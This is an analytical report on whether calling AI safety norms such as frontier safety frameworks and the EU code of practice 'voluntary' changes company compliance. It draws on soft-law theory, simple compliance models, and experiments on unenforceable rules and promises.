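# Does Announcing That a Norm Is Non-Binding Weaken Compliance with AI Safety Standards?

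## What it means to say that a norm is not binding

A non-binding norm is a stated rule of conduct that can be broken without that in itself breaking a law or contract. Most AI safety rules are non-binding, and the companies and public bodies that write them usually say so in the text. That statement might affect who adopts a norm, how much they promise and whether they comply, or it might have no effect.

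A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, describes itself in its opening sentence as "our voluntary framework". It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it says are "not hard commitments" but public goals on which Anthropic will openly grade its progress. Missing one of these goals does not in itself break any law.

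The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary in a different way. Providers may follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission calls the code "a voluntary tool" in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but the duties are law and also bind providers that decline to sign. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Lawyers call the AI Act a legal backstop, meaning a binding law that applies if companies ignore a voluntary norm or the norm fails.

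### Four things inside the word "binding"

Someone who calls a norm binding may mean that the law requires it, that its wording is unambiguous, that somebody checks compliance, or that a breach has consequences. A norm can have some of these properties without the others. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which set out to describe treaties, divides legal character into three dimensions and argues that each can vary independently. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the actors, so that others can judge their conduct by the procedures and arguments of law. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule and to settle disputes about it.

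For AI norms, it helps to divide delegation into monitoring, which means checking conduct against the norm, and sanction, which means penalizing a breach. An outside reviewer of an AI company can often do no more than publish findings, while a customer who leaves penalizes the company without needing authority from anyone.

Each of the four can exist largely without the others. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer was a legally binding treaty, but most of its substantive commitments were general or only urged states to act, and it had no institution with independent authority. Technical standards are precise even when no law requires them, and firms follow them because they expect other firms to do the same.

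Monitoring is harder to find in a pure form. The nearest case in the classification by Abbott and colleagues is an office of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, the High Commissioner on National Minorities. Its mandate is to prevent conflicts and includes no formal authority to implement norms, but its holder pressed governments to respect them all the same. A closer parallel to AI is Agenda 21, the long plan of action that states adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development. It has no legal force, yet, as Shelton (2008), in *Soft Law*, points out, a UN commission supervises how states carry it out. (It is also detailed, so it has precision as well.)

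Sanction can occur without any of the other three. Shelton observes that states sometimes retaliate against a government that fails to implement a non-binding norm, and that the retaliation can look exactly like a lawful response to a broken treaty. For example, a government may recall its ambassador or stop foreign aid because another state broke the law or because it dislikes that state's policy.

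Anthropic's policy shows that a voluntary commitment can still be precise and monitored. The policy creates no legal obligation, but in it the company promises to publish a Risk Report, its assessment of the dangers of its own models, every three to six months, and to share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. It also promises to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. These terms are considerably more precise than the Vienna Convention's, and they include monitoring, though Anthropic commissions the review itself and limits it to procedure.

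Lawyers disagree about whether "binding" admits of degrees. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) attributes the disagreement to people's different roles. A judge, looking at an instrument after the fact, treats it as either binding or not, while negotiators can make an agreement more or less binding by choosing looser wording or leaving out a court. The paper sides with the negotiators, but the judge's sense is more useful for studying the effect of a label, because a company that writes "non-binding" on a document makes a claim about legal obligation and leaves the other three components open.

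Writers disagree in the same way about the term soft law. In the narrow sense, it means non-binding instruments that states or public bodies issue to guide conduct, such as declarations, guidelines and codes of conduct. Shelton thinks the name is a misnomer because such texts are not law at all, but uses it for convenience. Shaffer and Pollack use it more widely, for any arrangement that is weak in obligation, precision or delegation, which would make the Vienna Convention soft law too. The wide sense is awkward for this report because it covers both vague treaties, which are binding, and precise voluntary codes, which are not.

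### What AI norms state about their own status

The stated status of a norm is what its issuer writes in it about its legal force, such as "voluntary", "shall" or "not a hard commitment". This status can change from one paragraph of a document to the next. In its policy, Anthropic commits to a set of governance measures, sets out plans that it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do, adds goals that it will grade itself on, and recommends industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It also makes promises that apply only in certain competitive situations, for instance if it has a clear lead. Anthropic was already mixing statuses in October 2024, when an entry on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) included "non-binding descriptions" of safeguards it was then planning alongside an account of the policy's requirements.

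A norm can be firmly worded without being legally binding. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version of its frontier safety framework, states that the company does not deploy models above a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and it refers to "our commitments". A reader who saw only those sentences might think they were legally binding. But OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the same text as "a living document" that the company expects to keep revising.

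Some arrangements lie between a voluntary norm and a plain legal duty. Under "comply or explain", which Britain's corporate governance code applies to listed companies, a company must either follow a recommendation or state publicly that it does not and why. Anthropic has voluntarily made a similar promise to either keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy deviations. A presumption of conformity is a legal rule under which authorities treat anyone who follows a given standard as complying with the law, unless someone shows otherwise. Nobody has to follow the standard, but a company that does has less to prove.

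The table compares the main AI safety norms. The White House commitments are promises on testing, security and transparency that seven AI companies first made to the Biden administration in July 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made further promises, which included publishing frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI (2025) called its Seoul promises voluntary in a progress update before the next summit. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from NIST, the US government's standards institute. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, is included for contrast.

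| Norm | Stated status | Relation to binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, 2026) | "Voluntary framework"; roadmap goals "not hard commitments" | Anthropic handles duties under laws such as SB 53 in separate documents |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, 2025) | "Living document" with firmly worded rules and "commitments" | Includes practices that go beyond legal requirements |
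| White House commitments (2023) | Voluntary | The commitments create no legal duty |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | The commitments create no legal duty |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary | The framework creates no legal duty |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | "Voluntary tool" | One way to show compliance with the AI Act, which binds signatories and others alike |
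| California's SB 53 (2025) | Mandatory | It is itself the law |

The two company rows are a simplification, because the same company may now publish both a voluntary text and a legally required one on the same risks. OpenAI (2026) did this in May when it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with California's act and the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

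Issuers describe nearly everything above the last row as voluntary, which makes it hard to measure the effect of that description. AI has few pairs of norms that differ only in stated status, so much of the usable evidence has to come from treaties, industry codes and experiments on other subjects.

### Adoption, compliance, depth and effect

Adoption means signing, endorsing or publishing a norm as one's own. It can be partial. For example, the European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole EU code, but lists xAI as a signatory to only one chapter.

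Compliance is conduct that conforms to the norm, whatever caused it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the example of the former Soviet states, which came into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties in the 1990s because economic collapse, rather than the treaties, had reduced their factories' emissions.

The depth of a norm is how far its adopters must depart from what they would have done anyway in order to comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) give this definition in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They admit that depth is hard to measure, since nobody observes what would have happened without the norm, and suggest using either the state of affairs at signing or a projection of the earlier trend as the baseline. In a field that moves as fast as AI, the first method can mislead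 badly. A norm that calls for doubling safety testing would seem to require a large change from a company that was about to double it anyway.

Effect, finally, is the change in conduct that the norm causes. Raustiala calls this effectiveness and counts only observable changes in the desired direction.

Companies can comply with a norm that has no effect on what they do. Suppose ten AI companies test each new model before release, nine of them for five weeks and one for two. A norm then asks for at least four weeks of testing, and nobody changes anything. Compliance is 90 percent, but the effect is zero. The norm is shallow because it asks for an average of only 0.2 weeks more testing per company than they were already doing.

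Suppose the norm had been twelve weeks instead, 7.3 weeks more than the current average. Three of the nine slower testers go up to twelve weeks, five go up to eight, and the remaining two companies stay where they were. Compliance is now only 30 percent, but average testing time has risen by 3.6 weeks, from 4.7 to 8.3, whereas the original norm added no testing despite its excellent compliance record.

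A norm's compliance rate can be a poor guide to how much the norm changes behavior. Raustiala writes that, for most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, and the quotas changed almost nothing. Even that compliance is in some doubt, because evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. Most drivers, by contrast, exceed speed limits, yet the limits seem to hold speeds down. When Montana replaced its numerical daytime limit with a standard of reasonableness in the 1990s, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first few months.

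Shallow norms are common because states choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras in a district with 75 percent fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than those in a rival district, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearsed less had probably switched to easier pieces. A company that writes its own safety framework has even more freedom than a state to choose its commitments.

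Compliance depends on who adopts a norm as well as on what the norm says. If only the nine companies that test for five weeks in the invented case had adopted the four-week norm, every adopter would comply, the one non-adopter would not, and the adopters would test for three weeks longer. That whole gap would be a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who chose to join rather than from any effect of joining.

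Labeling a norm "voluntary" could lower compliance and still increase the norm's total effect, if the label drew in more adopters or persuaded them to accept a more demanding norm. The label could also raise compliance but reduce the total effect, if many signatories fully complied with a norm that required nothing of them.

### Two questions that the evidence must keep apart

The question is whether conduct changes when only the words about a norm's status change and the consequences stay the same. A clean test would give two groups the same rule, checks and penalties, and tell only one group that the rule is voluntary. "Consequences" here covers only what the law or a contract attaches to a breach. Employees, customers and journalists may well react more harshly to a broken "commitment" than to a missed "goal", but that difference should count as an effect of the wording.

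The second question is whether conduct changes when the legal consequences change along with the wording, as when a legislature turns a voluntary code into a statute with fines. Any change in conduct then includes whatever effect the new wording has by itself, usually in an unknown proportion.

Real reforms tend to change even more than that. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, rather vague and weakly institutionalized. The later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights was binding, spelled out ideas the declaration had only sketched, and set up modest institutions to implement them. If governments behaved better under the covenant, the comparison alone could not show which change was responsible. The ozone treaties are a more useful pair. The Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 were both binding, and Abbott and colleagues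 rate both low on delegation, but the protocol was far more precise. A switch from non-binding to binding status therefore cannot explain any change in how states behaved after 1987.

The two questions also matter to different people. A company choosing between "we will" and "we aim to" in a policy that no regulator enforces needs an answer to the first, while a legislature deciding whether to back that policy with a law needs an answer to the second. A study of fines and inspections will be of very little use to the company in choosing its verb.

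## Theories of how legal status could change conduct

Most theories of legal status disagree about the terms of a single inequality. An adopter complies with a norm when

*c* < *L* + *R* + *F*

The cost of complying, *c*, is the extra cost beyond what the adopter would have done anyway. The expected legal sanction for a breach, *L*, is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. *R* is the expected loss of reputation, including the customers, employees or partners who would leave. *F* is felt obligation, the weight an adopter gives to keeping its word or obeying a rule for its own sake. Suppose a company faces a 10 percent chance of a $20 million fine, expects a breach to cost it $1 million in lost business, and would pay another $500,000 to keep its word. These add up to $3.5 million, so it will comply with a rule that costs $3 million and break one that costs $4 million.

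The inequality shows where the words "this norm is non-binding" could affect compliance, but it leaves out a good deal. People in a company feel obligations to different degrees, nobody can observe *F* directly, and some breaches are accidents that no one weighed up.

### What the label could do to each term

If no law enforces an industry code, *L* is already zero, and labeling the code "voluntary" cannot lower it. *L* falls only if a legislature removes a fine as well as changing the label. The label can still change what adopters believe about *L*, since a manager who mistook the code for law will stop worrying about fines. It may also affect a company's liability under other laws, because courts can penalize companies for misleading their customers, and "we aim to" is a safer phrase in such a case than "we will".

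Theorists of international agreements mostly expect wording to matter through its effect on reputation. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that treaties make promises more credible because states stake their national reputation on keeping them, while informal agreements have a more ambiguous status. Lipson does not think that a court or police force stands behind treaties, and calls the term "binding agreement" in international affairs "a misleading hyperbole" (quoted in Shaffer and Pollack). On this view, the term still matters because a state that uses it signals that it is serious and so loses more reputation if it defaults. The theory therefore concerns the effect of the label itself, assuming almost no legal sanctions.

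This argument depends on an audience that notices breaches and cares how the promise was worded. But observers learn more about a company's character when it keeps an unenforced promise to its own disadvantage than when it obeys a law under threat of a fine. The inequality should use the gap between how observers regard a company that complies and one that does not, and a "voluntary" label might raise the credit for complying while reducing the blame for a breach.

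Announcing that a norm is non-binding could also raise or lower felt obligation. People who think that law deserves obedience as such will feel less bound by a text that disclaims being law, but people who resent compulsion may be more loyal to a promise they made freely. Shaffer and Pollack describe constructivists, who hold that states form their interests through dealings with one another. These scholars often favor soft law because it can build shared norms and common purpose without the worry of litigation. If they are right, *F* could start low under a non-binding norm and grow over the years, so a study of the first few months would miss the growth.

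### Why parties choose the weaker promise

Parties often avoid binding language, even though it may make a promise more credible. Lipson argues that they do so to avoid a formal and visible pledge. Informal agreements also spare governments from ratification, and they are quicker to reach and easier to change or abandon. They can still address major issues, as when the United States and the Soviet Union used one to settle the Cuban missile crisis.

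Andrew Guzman, as summarized by Shaffer and Pollack, argues that states do not know whether they will later want to break a rule, so they choose soft law to reduce the consequences of a possible breach. In the inequality, they deliberately keep *R* low.

Another reason to keep penalties low is what lawyers call loss avoidance. Penalties between states usually destroy value. A trade sanction, for example, hurts the state that imposes it as well as the target. A harder agreement prevents some breaches but makes each remaining breach more damaging for everybody. If a soft agreement leads to ten breaches, each causing a loss of 2 from the breach itself and 1 from retaliation, the total loss is 30. If a hard version cuts the breaches to six but raises the loss from retaliation to 5 per breach, the total rises to 42. With only two breaches, the hard version's total would be 14. The argument applies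 less well to a domestic regulator, because a fine moves money to the treasury without destroying it, though legal fees and delays are still a waste.

Politicians may even design penalties with their own future breaches in mind. *International Law and International Relations*, a collection edited by Simmons and Steinberg (2007), reprints the closing pages of the article by Downs and colleagues, which describe how this works in trade. Leaders know that in a recession some industry will offer a lot of political support in return for protection from imports. They therefore set penalties high enough to prevent constant violations but low enough that they can break the rules when an industry offers enough support.

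Weak legal status can also bring in parties who disagree. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue, according to a paper by Abbott and colleagues, that partly legalized arrangements may best accommodate diverse interests. An AI company that is sure it can meet a testing rule and one that has doubts might both sign if neither has to accept a court's reading of the text. This advantage shrinks if the soft text acquires legal effects elsewhere. Shaffer and Pollack argue that soft-law forums "harden" when states link them to binding regimes, and that bargaining in them then becomes more strategic. This could plausibly happen with a voluntary code that a regulator will use to judge compliance with a statute, because its drafters have reason to fight over each clause as if it were law.

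### Ten firms and one code

A firm's decision to join a code follows a different rule from its decision to comply. It joins if membership is worth more to it than any cost every member bears plus the cost of either complying or breaking the promise, whichever is lower.

In a hypothetical example, ten firms have compliance costs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Joining the code is worth 5 to each firm, perhaps because customers prefer members. The code is non-binding, and a firm that breaks its promise to comply loses 3.5 in reputation. All ten firms join because none has to lose more than 3.5, which is less than the 5 it gains. The three firms with costs of 1, 2 and 3 comply, and the other seven break the promise because they lose less that way.

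Suppose the code is now binding on firms that join, with a penalty so large that no member would choose to breach it. Each member also bears a legal exposure of 2.5, which covers lawyers, record keeping and the risk of a mistaken accusation. A firm now joins only if its compliance cost plus 2.5 is less than 5, so only the firms with costs of 1 and 2 join, and both comply. If the exposure is 0.5, the firms with costs of 1 to 4 join and comply.

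| Version of the code | Firms that join | Firms that comply | Compliance rate among members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Binding, legal exposure of 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Binding, legal exposure of 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Going from the first row to the second, the compliance rate more than triples while the number of firms that comply falls from three to two. In the third row both figures are higher than under the non-binding code. What decides the matter is whether the value of joining, minus the legal exposure, is greater than the reputational cost of a broken promise. With an exposure of 2.5 the comparison is 2.5 against 3.5, and the non-binding code wins. With an exposure of 0.5 it is 4.5 against 3.5, and the binding code wins. (For exposures between 1 and 2 they tie at three firms each.)

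The example assumes that joining is still worth 5 when seven members in ten are breaking their promises. Customers might notice the breaches and value membership less. If the value of joining fell to 3, no firm would gain by joining a non-binding code and then breaking it, because the breach would cost 3.5. The firms with compliance costs of 1 and 2 would join and comply, and the firm with a cost of 3 would be indifferent between doing so and staying out. The non-binding code would then have a perfect compliance record because only firms that would comply had joined. This selection effect also complicates comparisons of real agreements.

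"Binding" here means binding on firms that choose to join, as a treaty or contract is. A statute that applied the same prohibitive penalty to all ten firms would make all ten comply, unless some left the market. The argument that binding status drives away participants is therefore much stronger for treaties and opt-in codes than for ordinary legislation, which firms can lobby against but cannot opt out of. It also matters which firms comply. If the firm with a cost of 10 runs the most dangerous AI system, that firm would not comply under any of the three versions of the code.

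### Deeper promises need stronger penalties

Negotiators can also change how much a rule requires. Suppose they halve the requirements of the binding code with an exposure of 2.5, which also halves each of the ten firms' compliance costs. Four firms now join and comply instead of two, and a fifth is indifferent. But each complying firm does only half as much as the original code required, so the total change in conduct is the same.

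Downs and colleagues model how the depth of a treaty affects the punishment needed to enforce it, using two countries that agree to cut tariffs. Without an agreement, each country charges a tariff of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more in the short run by cheating, and as the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. The only punishment is that the other country abandons the agreement for a number of periods. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threat of two periods of punishment. Even a threat to abandon the agreement forever can support a cut of at most 37.19 percent, if future gains are discounted at an interest rate of 5 percent.

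In this model, a punishment is sufficient if the violator loses at least as much from it as it gained from the violation, even if the punishment is not legal and does not match the offense. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement may be decentralized, as when the United States acts alone under its own laws to enforce agreements on fisheries and wildlife. Calling a norm "binding" therefore has no independent effect in this theory. A non-binding norm backed by a credible threat should work as well as a treaty backed by the same threat, and both should fail if they require more than the threat can support.

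Downs and colleagues argued against what they call the managerial school, which includes the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. Managerialists hold that states mostly intend to keep their agreements, and that when they fail, it is usually because of ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes outside their control. They therefore consider punishment irrelevant and recommend clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. On this view, an AI company would typically miss a safety commitment because the text was unclear or its evaluation team was too small, and calling the commitment "binding" would do little to fix either problem.

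The historical cases mostly favor Downs and colleagues. Trade fits their theory well. Governments used formal sanctions only once under the old trade agreement, GATT, while the deeper cuts of the Uruguay Round came with a new organization, the WTO, that authorizes retaliation almost automatically. The START nuclear treaty fits less well, because it cut warheads by about 40 percent without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that those cuts may not have been as deep as they look, since the Soviet political system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. They may be right, but revising estimates of depth after an awkward case makes the theory hard to refute.

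Both schools can offer an explanation for why oil tankers complied with some pollution rules more than others. Tankers complied almost perfectly with rules requiring separate ballast tanks, but much less with limits on discharging oil at sea. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the typical fine. A managerialist could answer that a missing tank is much easier to see than a discharge in the open ocean. Both sets of rules were binding, so the comparison provides evidence about detection and sanctions, but not about the effect of labeling a rule non-binding.

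The same article ends by raising the possibility that a small group of willing states could set and enforce a deeper standard than a large group could. Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether states must choose between many members and deep cooperation.

### Law as a signal and a focal point

The American law professor Richard McAdams has developed two accounts of how law can change conduct without sanctions. One concerns coordination. When two drivers approach a junction, each would like to go first, but both would rather wait than crash. If one road has a yield sign, both expect the driver on that road to wait, so waiting becomes that driver's best choice. The sign creates a focal point, a solution people choose because they expect others to choose it too. In the inequality, a focal point lowers *c*, because following a rule is less burdensome when others follow it.

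A focal point may not need legal force. If several AI companies would each willingly test their models for eight weeks as long as their rivals did the same, a non-binding code that named eight weeks could be enough. Calling the code non-binding would weaken compliance only if it led each company to expect the others to ignore the code. If each company would instead prefer to test for two weeks while its rivals tested for eight, no focal point can keep them at eight without some penalty. Whether a non-binding code can work therefore depends largely on which of these situations AI companies are in, and they may not agree about that themselves.

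McAdams's other account is that law changes behavior by giving people information. Legislators tend to follow public opinion, so a new ban on smoking in restaurants is evidence that many people disapprove of smoking there. Smokers may then stop because they expect more disapproval, even if nobody enforces the ban. A non-binding label can weaken this signal if the issuer could have made the rule compulsory and did not, since readers may infer that support was weak or that the danger was modest. But if the issuer has no power to make law, readers can't infer either from the label. The word "voluntary" should therefore matter more in a code from a parliament than in one from a trade association.

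### When sanctions crowd out willingness

In all the accounts so far, adding a legal sanction strengthens the other reasons to comply or leaves them unchanged. Crowding-out theory holds that the sanction can weaken them. A person who kept a promise out of loyalty may begin to treat the fine as a price for breaking it, and partners who trusted each other may start to keep records for their lawyers.

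In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan explore whether too much outside enforcement could weaken self-enforcement of agreements between states. They draw on studies of contracts between individuals, which provide some evidence that coercive sanctions may crowd out self-enforcement. Their claim is cautious and rests on analogy, and a large AI company under pressure from investors may resemble neither an individual nor a state.

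The inequality shows when crowding out would reduce compliance. An adopter with a compliance cost of 3, a reputational stake of 1.5 and a felt obligation of 2 complies, because the stake and the obligation total 3.5. If a law then adds an expected fine of 1 and felt obligation drops to 0.4, the total falls to 2.9 and the adopter stops complying. With an expected fine of 3, the total would be 4.9 and the adopter would still comply, despite the same drop in felt obligation. Crowding out is therefore a risk mainly when sanctions are weak, and there is no reason in this argument to expect a severe and reliable penalty to lower compliance.

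### Predictions that separate the theories

The theories differ most clearly about what happens when somebody adds "non-binding" to a rule and changes nothing else.

| Account | Expected effect of the label alone | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | More adoption and less compliance, if outsiders can see both the breach and the wording | The same fall in compliance when breaches stay secret |
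| Felt obligation | A change in compliance even when breaches stay secret | No change in secret, among adopters who had noticed the label |
| Enforcement | No change while penalties stay the same | Adopters keep a costly norm although a breach would bring no penalty of any kind |
| Management | No change; clarity and capacity decide compliance | Capable adopters knowingly break a clear rule when it pays |
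| Focal point | Little change if adopters only want to match one another | A large fall in compliance although adopters still expect others to comply |
| Information | Less compliance if the issuer could have made the rule binding | An equal fall when the issuer has no power to make law |
| Crowding out | No firm prediction for the label; a small sanction may lower compliance | Small sanctions raise compliance as reliably as large ones |

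Several of these accounts could be true at once, which makes a finding of no effect hard to interpret. A non-binding label might reduce the reputational damage from a breach but also make people feel more obliged to comply, and the two effects could cancel out. The result would look the same if nobody had read the label. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to vary both the rule's stated status and whether outsiders can see breaches, which is much easier in a laboratory than in an industry.

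## Experiments that vary the stated force of a rule

A researcher can write a rule and decide separately whether to penalize people for breaking it. Economists often do this with public goods games. Suppose four players each receive 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so a player gets back half a token for every token put in. If all four put in everything, each ends up with 40. If one player keeps all 20 while the other three put in everything, that player ends up with 50 and the others with 30. In a single round, someone who cares only about money contributes nothing, so if a rule without penalties raises contributions, some players must have a motive besides money.

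### Requests with no penalty behind them

In *How laws affect behavior*, Galbiati and Vertova (2014) treat a law as an obligation backed by incentives and try to measure the effect of each separately. In a series of public goods games, they asked players for a minimum contribution and varied the incentives for meeting it. The request had a sizeable effect even with no incentive behind it. When they added incentives too weak to make contributing in a player's self-interest, the request strongly sustained cooperation.

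The size of the request matters too. *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games*, an earlier article by the same researchers, kept the incentives the same while varying the stated minimum contribution. Average contributions differed significantly with the minimum, but the effect wore off. The minimum changed how fast contributions declined but could not sustain cooperation by itself. A study of only the first few rounds would have considerably overstated the request's effect.

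In a working paper, Galbiati and Vertova (2007) attribute the effect to changes in both beliefs and preferences. A stated minimum can change what players expect from one another, as a focal point does, and how much they want to give, which is closer to felt obligation. These games show that a rule can change conduct without a sanction. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the label, because the experimenters varied the amount requested and the incentive without varying whether they called the same request voluntary or compulsory.

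Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, compared three legal regimes in a public goods game: no law, a "mild" law whose sanctions were too small to deter free-riding, and a "severe" law whose sanctions were large enough. In the working-paper version, they report that severe sanctions deterred free-riding almost perfectly. That comparison changes the rule and the penalty together, so it can't isolate the effect of a rule's stated status.

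Their more interesting comparison keeps the mild penalty fixed. When the experimenters imposed the mild law, it did not achieve compliance. When players chose it themselves by voting, compliance was much better. Voting for the law led players to expect cooperation, and people tended to comply if they expected many others to do so. (Some of the improvement could also be a selection effect, since a group that votes for a law may contain more people who were going to cooperate anyway.)

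The players who voted chose their rule, but they also learned something about one another. A company that writes its own safety policy learns very little about whether its rivals will keep theirs, so the experiment doesn't show that AI companies will keep their voluntary frameworks because they chose them. A joint code, such as the Seoul commitments, is closer to the vote, provided that the signatories believe each other.

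Research on climate agreements offers a more direct comparison of binding and non-binding rules. In *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) built a game around the Paris Agreement's rule that countries' commitments cannot decrease over time. They confirmed that this "ratchet" was harmful in the game, then added a minimum contribution for everybody, based on the lowest common denominator. They tested binding and non-binding versions of the minimum and found that the binding version made the ratchet more effective. However, a laboratory can make a minimum binding by refusing to accept anything smaller, which is a tighter constraint than most laws. The result is therefore evidence about removing the option to break a rule, and only very loose evidence about calling the rule binding.

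### Promises that nobody can enforce

AI companies' commitments are promises as well as rules. In *Norms and Contracting*, Kessler and Leider (2012) let people make simple contracts before playing one of four games. In every game, the most effective contract included an unenforceable "handshake" agreement to take the first-best action, the one that maximizes the players' combined payoff. Kessler and Leider argue that a contract establishes the norms of a relationship and that people dislike departing from those norms, whether or not anyone can penalize them.

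How much people dislike breaking an informal agreement seems to vary greatly. *A Meeting of the Minds* estimates how much people would give up to honor one in two games. The researchers first measured what people considered socially appropriate with and without an agreement, then used those ratings to predict what other players had done. In a "double dictator" game, in which each player decides how much to give the other, honoring an agreement was worth about 10 percent of total earnings. In a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete on price and can profit by undercutting each other, it was worth more than 120 percent.

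These percentages are estimates of *F*, the felt obligation in the compliance inequality. For someone who stood to earn $20, *F* would be about $2 in one game and more than $24 in the other, which is more than the person could earn. So no single figure for the value of a promise can be applied to AI companies. The Bertrand result is encouraging in one respect, because a safety race also tempts rivals to undercut each other. But the players were individuals spending their own winnings, while the people who run a company also answer to investors.

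The amount promised affects whether people keep an agreement. *Non-binding agreements in public goods experiments* (Dannenberg, 2016) compared agreements that required everyone to cooperate fully with ones that required only a minimum contribution. When players had no way to punish each other, the minimum-contribution agreements worked better because players were more likely to form and keep them. Players formed full-cooperation agreements at the beginning of the game, but some then failed to comply, and cooperation suffered.

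This fits the argument that deeper promises need stronger penalties. Halving the requirements of a binding code in the ten-firm example left the total change in conduct the same, but in Dannenberg's games the weaker agreement produced the better result. If AI companies respond in the same way, a voluntary code with a four-week testing standard could produce more testing over several years than one with a twelve-week standard, because each visible breach gives the other signatories a reason to stop complying.

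Dannenberg and Martinsson ran public goods games outside the laboratory, with members of forest user groups in Ethiopia and Nepal. Non-binding agreements had only a weak effect on cooperation in both places, even though promises between these members might be expected to carry unusual weight. The members had long depended on one another, and both countries are highly collectivist.

Most of these experiments compare an unenforceable promise with no promise or with a different one. They can help a company decide whether to publish a safety commitment, but they are less useful for deciding whether to add the label "voluntary" to one it has already written. That decision depends on how the label affects compliance when the promise stays the same.

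### Void terms in leases

Contracts often contain terms that no court would enforce. Signers usually don't know this, so a researcher can tell some of them and see whether they behave differently. The legal position is the same for everyone, and only the information differs. Telling signers that a term is unenforceable is close to announcing that a norm is non-binding.

Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, studied leases in Massachusetts, where a landlord cannot escape liability for negligence by writing a disclaimer into the lease, though many try. In an earlier sample of 70 leases, Furth-Matzkin found that 16 contained such a void disclaimer and 51 contained at least one unenforceable clause of any kind.

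The first experiment had 397 participants, all Massachusetts residents, about 92 percent of whom were current or former renters. Each imagined renting an apartment in Boston, then read and signed one of three leases that differed in a single clause. One lease correctly stated that the landlord was liable for damage caused by the landlord's negligence. Another contained the void disclaimer. The third had a clause about keys and locks and did not mention liability.

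Participants then read that they had complained to the landlord about a leaking roof, and that two months later rain came through it and ruined their television. Repairing the television would cost $200 and replacing it $400. Under Massachusetts law the landlord must pay, whatever the lease says. Participants described in their own words what they would do, and two coders who did not know the hypotheses classified the answers.

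Tenants who had signed the void disclaimer were about eight times more likely to bear the cost themselves than tenants whose lease stated the law correctly. They were also significantly more likely to do so than tenants whose lease was silent, which shows that the disclaimer did more than leave people as ignorant as before. The clause changed what people intended to do even though it had no legal force, apparently because they took it for law.

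A second experiment tested whether tenants would look up the law themselves. The void clause made them less likely to search online than a lease that didn't address the issue, and it still distorted their view of the law when they did search. In the third experiment, Furth-Matzkin gave tenants reliable information about their rights, which significantly reduced the effect of the void clause.

That last result is evidence that telling people a term does not bind them can weaken compliance with it. Furth-Matzkin cautions that people have a limited ability to process legal disclosures in real life, so a notice in small print might do less. The effect may also be smaller for AI safety norms. A tenant gains nothing from paying for damage the landlord caused, and so has little reason to keep complying once the legal threat disappears. An AI company may want its models to be safe and so value its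 own safety rules.

### Telling employees that a clause is unenforceable

A noncompete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. Some American states, including California, do not enforce these clauses, but employers there still use them. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2022) reports that employees tend to believe their noncompetes are enforceable even when they are not. The published version (Prescott and Starr, 2024) adds that this holds even for clearly unenforceable clauses. The mistaken belief likely leads employees to pass up better jobs and to think their employer is more likely to sue if they compete.

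Prescott and Starr then ran an experiment in which they told employees whether their own noncompete was enforceable. The information changed what employees believed and how they expected to behave. But employees who learned that their noncompete was unenforceable still seemed to weigh it when deciding whether to change jobs.

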